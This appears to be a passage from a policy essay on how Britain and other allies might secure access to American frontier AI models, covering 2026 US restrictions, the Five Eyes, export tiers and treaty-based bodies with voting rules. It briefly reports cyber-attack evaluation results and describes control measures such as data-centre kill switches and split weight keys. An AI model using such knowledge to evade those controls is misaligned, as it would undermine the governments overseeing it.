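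On 24 September Politico reported a different explanation, that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. The report appeared two days after President Trump met Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

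Accounts differ on how forceful the White House was. City AM's headline is *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, but in the summary below it Koopman (2026) writes that the White House asked them to. Butcher later wrote that it had "ordered" them. "Asked" fits the evidence best. Axios reported at the time that the June letter imposed a licence requirement, with financial and civil penalties for breaking it, but no similar document has surfaced for September. Anthropic appears to have complied anyway.

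A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". In June an official had told Axios much the same about the cut-off, and suggested that hardening the government's national security apparatus might take a few weeks.

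AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which is odd if the policy covered every model. American agencies may have finished early and left AISI time to test, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

Being second in line can leave British testers with no time at all. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and American agencies take 30 days to review it, AISI has ten days to test it and persuade the company to change anything. If the developer hands the model over only 30 days before launch, AISI has none. The problem gets worse if developers share models as late as possible, which US officials reportedly encouraged them to do in August.

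The security argument for this order is weaker for testing than for operational access. An ally that used a new model to search for software flaws might find one in American systems before the Americans had fixed it. But AISI wants to examine the model itself, and making it wait does not help patch American networks. A second group of testers adds another place where secrets could leak, though Washington could address that by setting conditions on how AISI handles the model. The delay also has a disadvantage for Washington, because British testers may find weaknesses in a model's safeguards that CAISI has missed.

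It is still unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have lost interest in British testing, or it may have done as Washington asked. Butcher attributes the decision to White House pressure, but the news that Anthropic had declined came out two weeks before anyone reported the pressure. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to include international partners, which would fit either explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

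### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access for safety testing without going against the administration (Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, said the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan.

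Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But British testers had been without Mythos 5.1 since 9 September at the latest, so they had waited at least 32 days by the time of the Telegraph report. That is a long delay because companies' internal models are only about two months ahead of their public ones.

The reversal removed an American objection but gave Britain no right to access. Developers may share their models with AISI, but they don't have to, and the White House has not publicly ruled out objecting again. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted. Nothing made public by early December had made that access more secure.

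### What Britain offers in return

Britain's best offer to developers is its skill in testing models. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. CEPA says AISI won the companies' trust partly by hiring leading researchers from DeepMind and other laboratories. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. A developer that shares a model with AISI therefore gets scrutiny from experts whose tools it may already know.

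In their assessment of Kimi K3, for example, AISI and CAISI tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same performance. Even so, a government deciding how urgently to patch its networks would want to know these results.

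Britain's intelligence ties are another reason to guarantee it access. It already exchanges secrets with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, and its agencies study AI-run cyberattacks themselves. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. If British agencies can recognise an AI-run attack, they can warn their American colleagues about it. This argument supports operational access, which is the kind Britain has least of, more than it supports access for testing.

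AISI is also useful because it doesn't answer to the US president. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought want trusted foreign governments to be among those with access to strategic AI abilities, partly because a head of state might misuse those abilities. A British team could help guard against such misuse, including by the White House, if it had enough access to see what a model can do. But under the September policy, British testers would see a model only after the White House's own agencies had finished with it.

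None of this gives Britain much leverage, because Washington can build up its own testers and has been doing so. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see growing competition from American nonprofits. British testing remains valuable as a second opinion, but Washington showed in September that it was willing to do without one for a while.

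### What Britain lacks

Britain has no frontier developer under its own control. Its researchers helped build Google DeepMind, but the company's home government is the US government. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most important AI capabilities, or on what terms. Britain's spending on its own computing may eventually help, though building a frontier model takes more than data centres.

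Parliament could legally require developers to give AISI access. Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. A law could, for example, make British testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This would work well against a company that had become reluctant to share its models, because Britain is a market worth keeping, but it would not work against an American order. If the US government told a developer not to share a model, the developer would presumably obey and delay its British launch, leaving both AISI and British customers without the model.

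Dependence may also limit what a British government feels able to do, since a minister who may have to call Washington about the next model has a reason to be careful. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Nobody has shown that the diplomats were worried about access to models in particular. Dependence has not silenced Britain, either. The day after the Telegraph reported the October reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that frontier laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves.

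If Britain lost access to American models, it could fall back on models whose weights are public. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. That delay is tolerable for much government work, but the gap is wider on the hardest tasks. In a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. These open models are also Chinese, which would make them an awkward choice for protecting British ministries.

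### Company goodwill and American permission

Britain's access to models for testing depends on company goodwill. Developers made the 2023 pledges and the later agreements, and AISI has no power to enforce them. Joint work with CAISI is co-operation between two governments and doesn't entitle Britain to see any particular model. Any operational access Britain has comes through ordinary commercial terms, which did not protect British users in June.

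The US government has promised Britain very little, and its main role is to permit or forbid what the companies offer. It forbade access by law in June, discouraged it by request in September and allowed it again in October. Britain has no guaranteed access as defined here, even for testing. To get it, Britain would need a binding promise of access from each developer and a binding promise from the US government not to block it. A British statute could replace the developers' promises, but not the US government's.

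## Access for a group of allies

When Britain asked for an exemption from the June 2026 cut-off, a Trump official replied that exempting any single country would be illogical. Guaranteeing access to a group of allies would avoid part of that problem, because the US government would decide which countries qualified before a crisis instead of having to justify an exception during one. The group could be an existing intelligence partnership, a list of countries in a published rule, or the members of a joint project to build frontier models.

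### The Five Eyes in 2026

The Five Eyes would be the easiest group to start with. Its agencies have exchanged secrets since the 1940s and already have cleared staff and secure networks. But neither its members nor the AI companies publicly guaranteed the group access to frontier AI in 2026.

OpenAI made the most concrete offer. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company was starting to brief Five Eyes members and get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had adapted for defensive security work. OpenAI had also demonstrated the model that week to about 50 federal cyber specialists in Washington. Reuters said in *OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not confirm the story and that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

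This was operational access, since an agency with an account could search its own systems for flaws. But a source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. An Australian agency would therefore have been, much like a bank, a customer that OpenAI had approved and could later drop. OpenAI was also free to serve governments outside the partnership. By 1 July the European Commission had access to a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to a Commission spokesperson cited by Axios.

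On 22 June, ten days after the cut-off, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies issued a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they cited no classified evidence, although their conclusion matched what outside experts had been saying. Most of their advice to business leaders was familiar, such as patching faster and replacing old systems, but they also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence.

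That last piece of advice was awkward because, on the day they gave it, the cut-off was still keeping every agency in Canberra and Ottawa from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The agency heads called their partnership "deep and transparent", but they were referring to sharing information about threats and did not mention sharing models.

Information about threats is valuable, but it can't fully replace access to a model. The NSA may report flaws in widely used software, but it is much less likely to examine the software that runs New Zealand's tax office. New Zealand would need to use a model itself to check that software.

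The five countries came closest to a joint promise of access when their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), the ministers committed to "deepen collaboration with industry", including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". The stated aims were to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security.

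The ministers promised to collaborate with companies, and they gave access as one example of what that might include. They did not agree to share models among the five governments, or say whether access would go to the governments or to the hospitals and power companies they are trying to protect. Because they set no deadline, Washington could still call access timely if American agencies kept a model to themselves for 30 days before allies saw it. The ministers also described no procedure for granting access or appealing against a refusal. They run interior and security departments, while the June cut-off was ordered by the Commerce Department.

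The passage is still of some use because its stated purposes suggest operational access, which allies have found harder to get than testing access. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, and a shared answer could eventually help define which models an access agreement covers. But the White House's request to hold new models back from British testers became public within a month, and the communiqué was too vague for anyone to show that the request violated it.

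A real guarantee would be much more specific. For example, the United States might promise that once federal agencies have had a new model for ten days, it will not stop developers from giving named agencies in the other four countries hosted access to it. The Five Eyes governments appear to have published nothing like that.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States has once ranked friendly countries in a published rule on AI exports, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule tightened controls on AI chips and added a control on model weights, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the first of its kind. BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful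 cyberattacks.

The new control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Anyone exporting these weights to any country would have needed a licence or an exception. Openly published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

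The framework sorted countries into three tiers, which Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide, sets out. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies:

- the other Five Eyes members: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom
- ten EU states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden
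- Norway, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an organisation based in one of these places could receive controlled weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met American security standards. The conditions included keeping the weights on dedicated machines, vetting staff and limiting how quickly data could leave. These allies could also buy chips with few restrictions.

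The bottom tier contained China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, and nobody could supply them with controlled weights. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel and Singapore. BIS would by default refuse to license weights for organisations based there. These countries could import up to about 1,700 advanced chips per order without a licence, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). Beyond that, each country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 such chips from 2025 to 2027, or up to twice as many if its government gave Washington security assurances.

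The difference between the tiers would have mattered most to a government that wanted its own copy of a model. If an American developer had been willing to supply one, a German ministry could have run it in a secure data centre in Berlin. A Polish ministry would almost certainly have failed to get a licence, though it could still have used a hosted model. The rule even allowed companies from top-tier countries to keep controlled weights in middle-tier countries if the facility was secure enough, and its terms for approved data centres did not prohibit those centres from offering remote access to models.

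The Diffusion Framework ranked countries by whether they could possess a model and placed few restrictions on hosted use. The June 2026 letter was much harsher because it stopped hosted use even for citizens of the closest allies.

Even top-tier countries had no guaranteed access. The rule removed a legal obstacle, but it did not require any developer to supply a model, and BIS could amend the list of favoured countries. A top-tier ally would still have needed a binding promise from a company, as Britain does now.

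### Objections from the countries left out

European complaints were mostly about chips, but many would apply to any list of favoured allies. The US export rule left 17 EU members outside the top tier, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and all three Baltic states. Members of the European Parliament objected that dividing the EU this way challenged the single market and endangered a common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The European Commission said Washington should see the EU as an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", Notes from Poland reported.

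The rule's effect on the single market was a practical concern as well as a matter of principle. The rule classified companies by where their ultimate parent was based, so the Berlin subsidiary of a Warsaw company would have counted as Polish. Two firms on the same street, subject to the same German and EU law, could have had different rights to the same model.

The excluded countries also found it hard to see what they had done wrong. According to Gibson Dunn, American officials thought middle-tier governments had not yet adopted suitable controls on advanced chips and computing power. That is a reasonable concern, and export controls vary within the EU. But PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, called the criteria unclear and questioned the omission of so many EU states, along with Israel and Switzerland. An analyst who spoke to Euronews (2025) found the choice of European countries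 "baffling". She suggested that Washington might have left some out because they were less advanced in AI, which she thought short-sighted. Portugal might not be buying big data centres in 2025, she said, but it could be five years later.

A government can keep such a list despite complaints like these if excluded countries know how to join. BIS could have published requirements, such as particular export laws and a data centre inspection, and moved any country that met them to the top tier. The rule let a middle-tier country earn a larger chip allowance by giving assurances, but it set out no comparable path to the top tier.

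On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that BIS, under the new administration, would rescind the framework, and told BIS officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was close to what the Europeans had been saying.

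The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS had promised a replacement but had given no timetable or details. More than a year later, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that no successor framework was in place.

The rescission removed a modest but written status for the 18 favoured allies. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated Japan and Germany, at least at first, like every other foreign country. Keeping the framework might not have protected them, because the department used powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which predates the framework. But allies could at least have pointed to a published policy. The same act directs BIS to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely", and the framework, despite its faults, came closer to that than a confidential letter with immediate effect.

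### Belfield's allied project

A ranking lets one government decide who deserves access. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, instead proposes that allies earn access by helping to build the model. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a US-led partnership between governments and companies. Its members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU or NATO countries, along with firms such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

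The partners would first agree on funding and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would then train one frontier model as a pilot and share access to it. If that worked, they would build a larger cluster of chips and train the next model. Eventually the chip makers might sell their newest products to the partnership first, or even exclusively, which would draw the remaining private projects into it.

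Belfield suggests two ways to provide access. The partnership could run the model centrally and let users in every member country connect to it. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, and these would adapt the model and offer it locally under monitoring. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad.

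The main precedent in the proposal is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under a US-led programme whose allied partners shared the cost. Partners fall into three tiers, which reflect their financial contributions and affect how much technology they receive, whether their companies can bid for contracts, and when they get the aircraft. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, similar to the cost of a data centre that could train a model with 10²⁹ operations, but concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

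A queue makes more sense for aircraft than for AI. Some buyers have to wait for jets because a factory can build only so many a year, but a hosted model can serve every partner on the same day if there is enough computing power. Making some partners wait longer would then be a political choice. A long wait could also make the lowest tier of access nearly worthless. Suppose the United States got a model in January, the top partners in February and the lowest tier in April. If internal models were still only about two months ahead of public ones, the lowest tier might be paying for a model hardly better than those already on sale, unless the partnership also delayed public release.

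The United States would stay in charge. Belfield considers voting systems but thinks they risk deadlock or the other members outvoting Washington. More likely, the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners, who could object or leave. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American agencies would be responsible for security. Members would agree terms before joining, so they could write guaranteed access into the founding deal, but they would still depend on the US government to honour it.

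### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a national one on seven standards. The table lists the three projects from best to worst on each.

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
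| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

These positions are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the paper acknowledges that specialists in AI governance disagree on the matter. Belfield argues that several democratic governments have a broader mandate than one government or a company. With more people watching, a leader would also find it harder to misuse the model or secretly plan a surprise attack on a rival. But involving more people makes secrets harder to keep, so the national project ranks first on security.

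The allied project's five first places may overstate its lead. Two of them, for "non-adversarial" and "peaceful", rest largely on the same argument about how rivals such as China would react. The ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so the table would look the same if an allied project were only slightly more legitimate than a national one but almost impossible to set up.

The allied option's ranking on misuse is more doubtful. It depends on allies being able to restrain Washington, but they would have no vote in the arrangement Belfield thinks most likely. They could raise an alarm if they saw enough of the project, and they could threaten to leave. That threat would matter only if the United States still needed their money, chips or staff.

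The argument for sharing costs with allies has weakened since 2024, because the United States may need their money less than it seemed to then. Belfield expected the largest training projects to require hundreds of billions of dollars and thought companies might struggle to take that risk alone. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Allies can still offer other things, above all their place in the chip supply chain.

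The ranking also compares ways of building AI, which is a broader question than who should have access to it. Governments could give allies early access to private companies' models without merging any laboratories. This would give up some of the control Belfield hopes for, but it would be much easier to arrange.

### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

The F-35 programme also tests whether contributing to a project secures access. Belfield's list of participating allies omits Turkey, which joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made hundreds of the jet's parts. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme, days after Turkey began receiving the Russian S-400 air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35.

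Turkey's contribution kept it involved in the programme for a while but did not get it the aircraft. Its companies continued to supply parts because the programme needed to find replacements. The jets already built for Turkey stayed in the United States, where its pilots had been training on them. The home government can keep a hosted model in the same way, even if a partner helped pay for it and knows it well.

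Washington had a serious security reason, and any partnership needs some way to remove a member that puts the others at risk. But the country leading the project decided what counted as a risk. In an AI partnership, the equivalent of the S-400 might be a Chinese-built data centre, or a ministry's use of a Chinese model on the same network. Before paying, members would want to know which dealings with China could end their access and who would judge disputed cases.

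Belfield's paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, as a warning. Britain and Canada gave the project research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

In June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, as Axios reported. There is no sign that the US had promised them access in return for joining. A country that wants access in exchange for its help has to get that written into the agreement.

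### Who is outside each group

Limiting access to the Five Eyes would exclude every EU member and all of America's Asian allies. The top tier of the Diffusion Framework included the Five Eyes and 14 other governments, but it left out most of the EU and several NATO members, including Turkey. Belfield's project could admit more countries over time, although it is meant for liberal democracies that have something to contribute. All of these groups would exclude China and the United Arab Emirates. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

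Poorer countries would have little chance of joining any of them. Belfield notes a moral case for sharing the benefits with these countries, since they would bear some of the risks of advanced AI. But Belfield also observes that many international agreements are exchanges, and does not say what these countries could offer in return.

Japan would have good reason to object to a Five Eyes boundary. In January 2025 the United States put it in the same tier as Britain and New Zealand, so a Five Eyes agreement would move it down though it had done nothing wrong. Five Eyes membership reflects the history of intelligence work among English-speaking countries, so it is a poor guide to which countries most need a model for cyber defence or could test one well. Belfield lists Japan, South Korea, France and Germany among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes, but not New Zealand.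 Japan also supplies part of the chip industry on which the models depend.

Washington could reply that New Zealand has decades of practice protecting American secrets at the highest level. This is a good argument for limiting who gets an unreleased model with dangerous hacking abilities, or a copy of its weights, but a weaker one for limiting hosted access to a model that more than 100 American companies and institutions already use. The United States could restrict the weights to a small group of countries and allow hosted use in a larger group, much as the Diffusion Framework did.

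A Five Eyes boundary would treat all 27 EU members alike, so it would not revive the 2025 complaint about splitting the single market. But EU states would have to rely on others to search for and report flaws in software that they also use. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that French president Emmanuel Macron warned after the cut-off that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The EU might also suspect that Washington would offer entry in return for weaker regulation. In July, while the two sides were planning talks expected to cover frontier models, the Commission's spokesperson said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

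Companies can extend some access to countries outside the group. Anthropic had said that its Glasswing programme would give Mythos to another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But after June, an excluded government could hardly rely on a place in a company programme.

Excluded allies will also look for ways around the boundary. The Japanese company Sakana AI already advertises a system that switches between publicly available models, offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Axios' *Global AI wars*. The system can replace one American model with another, but it would struggle if Washington restricted them all. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski draw that parallel, but they see no country other than the United States and China on a credible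 path to building frontier models independently. An excluded ally is more likely to turn to open models, and many of the best are Chinese. Washington therefore has a selfish reason to include allies beyond the Five Eyes.

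## Access through an international body

An international body would get its access by treaty and hold it for all its members, including countries that neither Washington nor Beijing would choose as a partner. A list of trusted allies always leaves some countries out, and the country that writes the list can change it. What members gained from an international body would depend on whether it used frontier models itself, shared out access among them, or built a model for them.

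### A body that uses models itself

The most modest arrangement would give an organisation's own staff hosted access. Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar, counting officials of international organisations among the trusted actors who might get strategic help from AI. The staff might use a model to plan famine relief, check a government's claims about a treaty, or search for flaws in software that hospitals in many countries share.

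The head of the organisation would normally decide how to use the model, under a board of member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites, works this way. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and its 35-country board settles most questions by simple majority.

Members could still disagree about how to handle what the staff discovered. If the staff found a serious flaw in software that controls power grids in 40 countries, the vendor's home government might want to keep it secret for a few weeks until the vendor had written a patch. Other governments would want to disconnect their systems that day. A board vote would be slow, and it would reveal the flaw to every country on the board, including any that might exploit it. Members would do better to agree on a disclosure rule in advance and let the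 staff apply it.

An international body could warn governments about what new models can do, which would slightly reduce the insider advantage. But a few hundred officials could not examine every member's networks, so governments would still need models of their own, as they do even with the Five Eyes' shared warnings.

### A body that distributes access

The IAEA is the best-known model for sharing a dangerous technology among many states. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy while ensuring, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. In the paper that describes the allied project, Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency with a similar dual mandate.

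The agency would set safety standards and check that developers met them. At first it would compare companies' publications with the rules. Later it might monitor data centres remotely, and eventually send in auditors to run tests, all of which is access for testing. In return, members would share the benefits of frontier AI. Belfield says these could include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good, but doesn't list early use of frontier models. A companion agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. That would give countries a strong reason to obey the rules, but a ministry with no frontier model to run on the chips would have limited use for them.

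For the agency to provide operational access, the home governments would have to promise it a fixed amount of hosted use, and it would need a formula for dividing that use. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has a formula that could be adapted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The paper proposes reserving 10% of the project's shares for countries that follow the project's rules, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If an agency divided all its computing time this way among 190 countries, each would get about 0.26% of the total from the equal half. India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about another 9% of the total from the population half, and Tuvalu would get almost nothing more.

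With a fixed formula, members would not have to argue over shares every year, but they would still disagree about when to suspend a member. The IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, is a useful precedent. It has held fuel since 2019 and has room for about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to load one large reactor. A country can buy from it if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel anywhere else, and its nuclear safeguards are in order. The IAEA's director general applies these conditions, so a country that has lost its supply in a political dispute does not need permission from the government that cut it off.

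An AI equivalent would hold a copy of a frontier model for countries in the position of Britain or Japan in June 2026. The bank would need its own data centre and a new copy every few months, because a model falls behind with each new release, whereas uranium keeps for decades. The best open models are only four to seven months behind on most cyber tasks, so a reserve copy of about that age would be hardly better than an open model anyone could download. The bank could cover the first months of a cut-off, but would then depend on new deposits from the government that had ordered the cut-off.

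The risks also differ. The bank's uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb, and a reactor uses it up. A model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 is already dangerous, and a thief could copy it unnoticed. Uranium also has several suppliers, so the IAEA could restock from another country if one refused to sell, whereas frontier models have only two home governments.

### A body that builds the model

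A body that owned a model would not need deposits from anyone. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Under the plan, no country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

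The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned first and would not give up its veto. It had reason to expect that the other members, most of them friendly to Washington, would outvote it. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of concessions would be just as hard to settle for AI. The leading country would want working inspections before it gave anything up, and its rival would suspect it of planning to keep its lead for good. But the Baruch Plan dealt with a monopoly that lasted four years, while an AI company's lead lasts about two months. If negotiators spent six months on the terms for one model, they would finish after it no longer mattered. A treaty would therefore have to cover future models that nobody had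 yet tested.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a similar monopoly for AI. The consortium would be the only institution in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce this by ordering cloud providers to block any other training run above a set amount of computing (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations). GPT-4, released seven months before the paper, took about 20 times that much to train. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

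The consortium would work on safer kinds of AI, and make its models more capable only after showing that the existing ones were safe. At first, members would get scientific results, such as new medicines. If general-purpose systems later proved controllable, member states might deploy them and share the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries join the ban while few people work on the most advanced research. They think countries without access to that research would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety.

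This would end the insider advantage of today's companies but create a new group of insiders. The consortium's scientists would have the world's only advanced models, in a facility that most member governments could not see into. Strict vetting and the threat of prison might stop leaks, but they would not give member governments an independent way to tell what the scientists were doing with the models. The proposal sets no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a companion set of policies, comes closest. It would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial, but does not explain how to settle a dispute among them.

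Forethought's plan has more detail, though its author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four others that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. Members would receive profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. Other countries that followed the rules would get cheap but restricted remote access to models.

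The draft treaty would give founding members some control over the project's infrastructure, but it does not promise members earlier use of a model than these other countries. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six. That would stop the United States from taking the model on its own. It would also let any four founders prevent everyone from unlocking it, so joining would not guarantee a country access.

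### Consensus, equal votes and weighted votes

Suppose five countries fund an international body that has access to frontier AI. They contribute 45%, 20%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the money, and they have to decide whether all members may use a new model. The table uses these invented shares to show what would happen under four voting rules.

| Rule | Support the largest funder needs | Whether the others can outvote it | Whether the smallest member can block alone |
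|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All four others | No | Yes |
| One state, one vote (simple majority) | Any two others | Yes, with three of their four votes | No |
| Votes weighted by contribution (simple majority) | Any one other | Yes, but only if all four unite, with 55% | No |
| Votes weighted by contribution (two-thirds majority) | Any two others except the two smallest | No | No |

Consensus protects small countries best, but any member can withhold agreement until it gets a favour. Equal votes give a country that pays 8% the same say as one that pays 45%, and the larger funder is unlikely to accept that. If votes are weighted by funding and decisions need a simple majority, the 8% country is as useful to the largest funder as the 20% country, because either takes it past half. If the largest funder's share rose to 52%, it could pass decisions alone.

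The power to block a decision can help or hurt a country that relies on access, depending on what happens when no decision passes. If members can use a new model only after a vote, the largest funder can keep it from them under the two-thirds rule by voting no. If the treaty instead gives them automatic access to each model and requires a two-thirds vote to suspend a member, the funder can't cut anyone off alone. A treaty meant to guarantee access should therefore make access the default.

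Weighted voting has worked before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. The US share would fall as new members joined, though never below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

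On some of those decisions, including the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. The United States could therefore outvote a united Europe with the support of all three, but it could not act alone. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States had given up later influence in exchange for control in the early years, when it expected the choices about technology to matter most. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse such a trade for AI if it expected its lead to grow. The United States also depends more on its allies now than it did then, since the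 most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands.

Forethought's plan for AGI borrows from Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. A 10% reserve would go to countries that followed the rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

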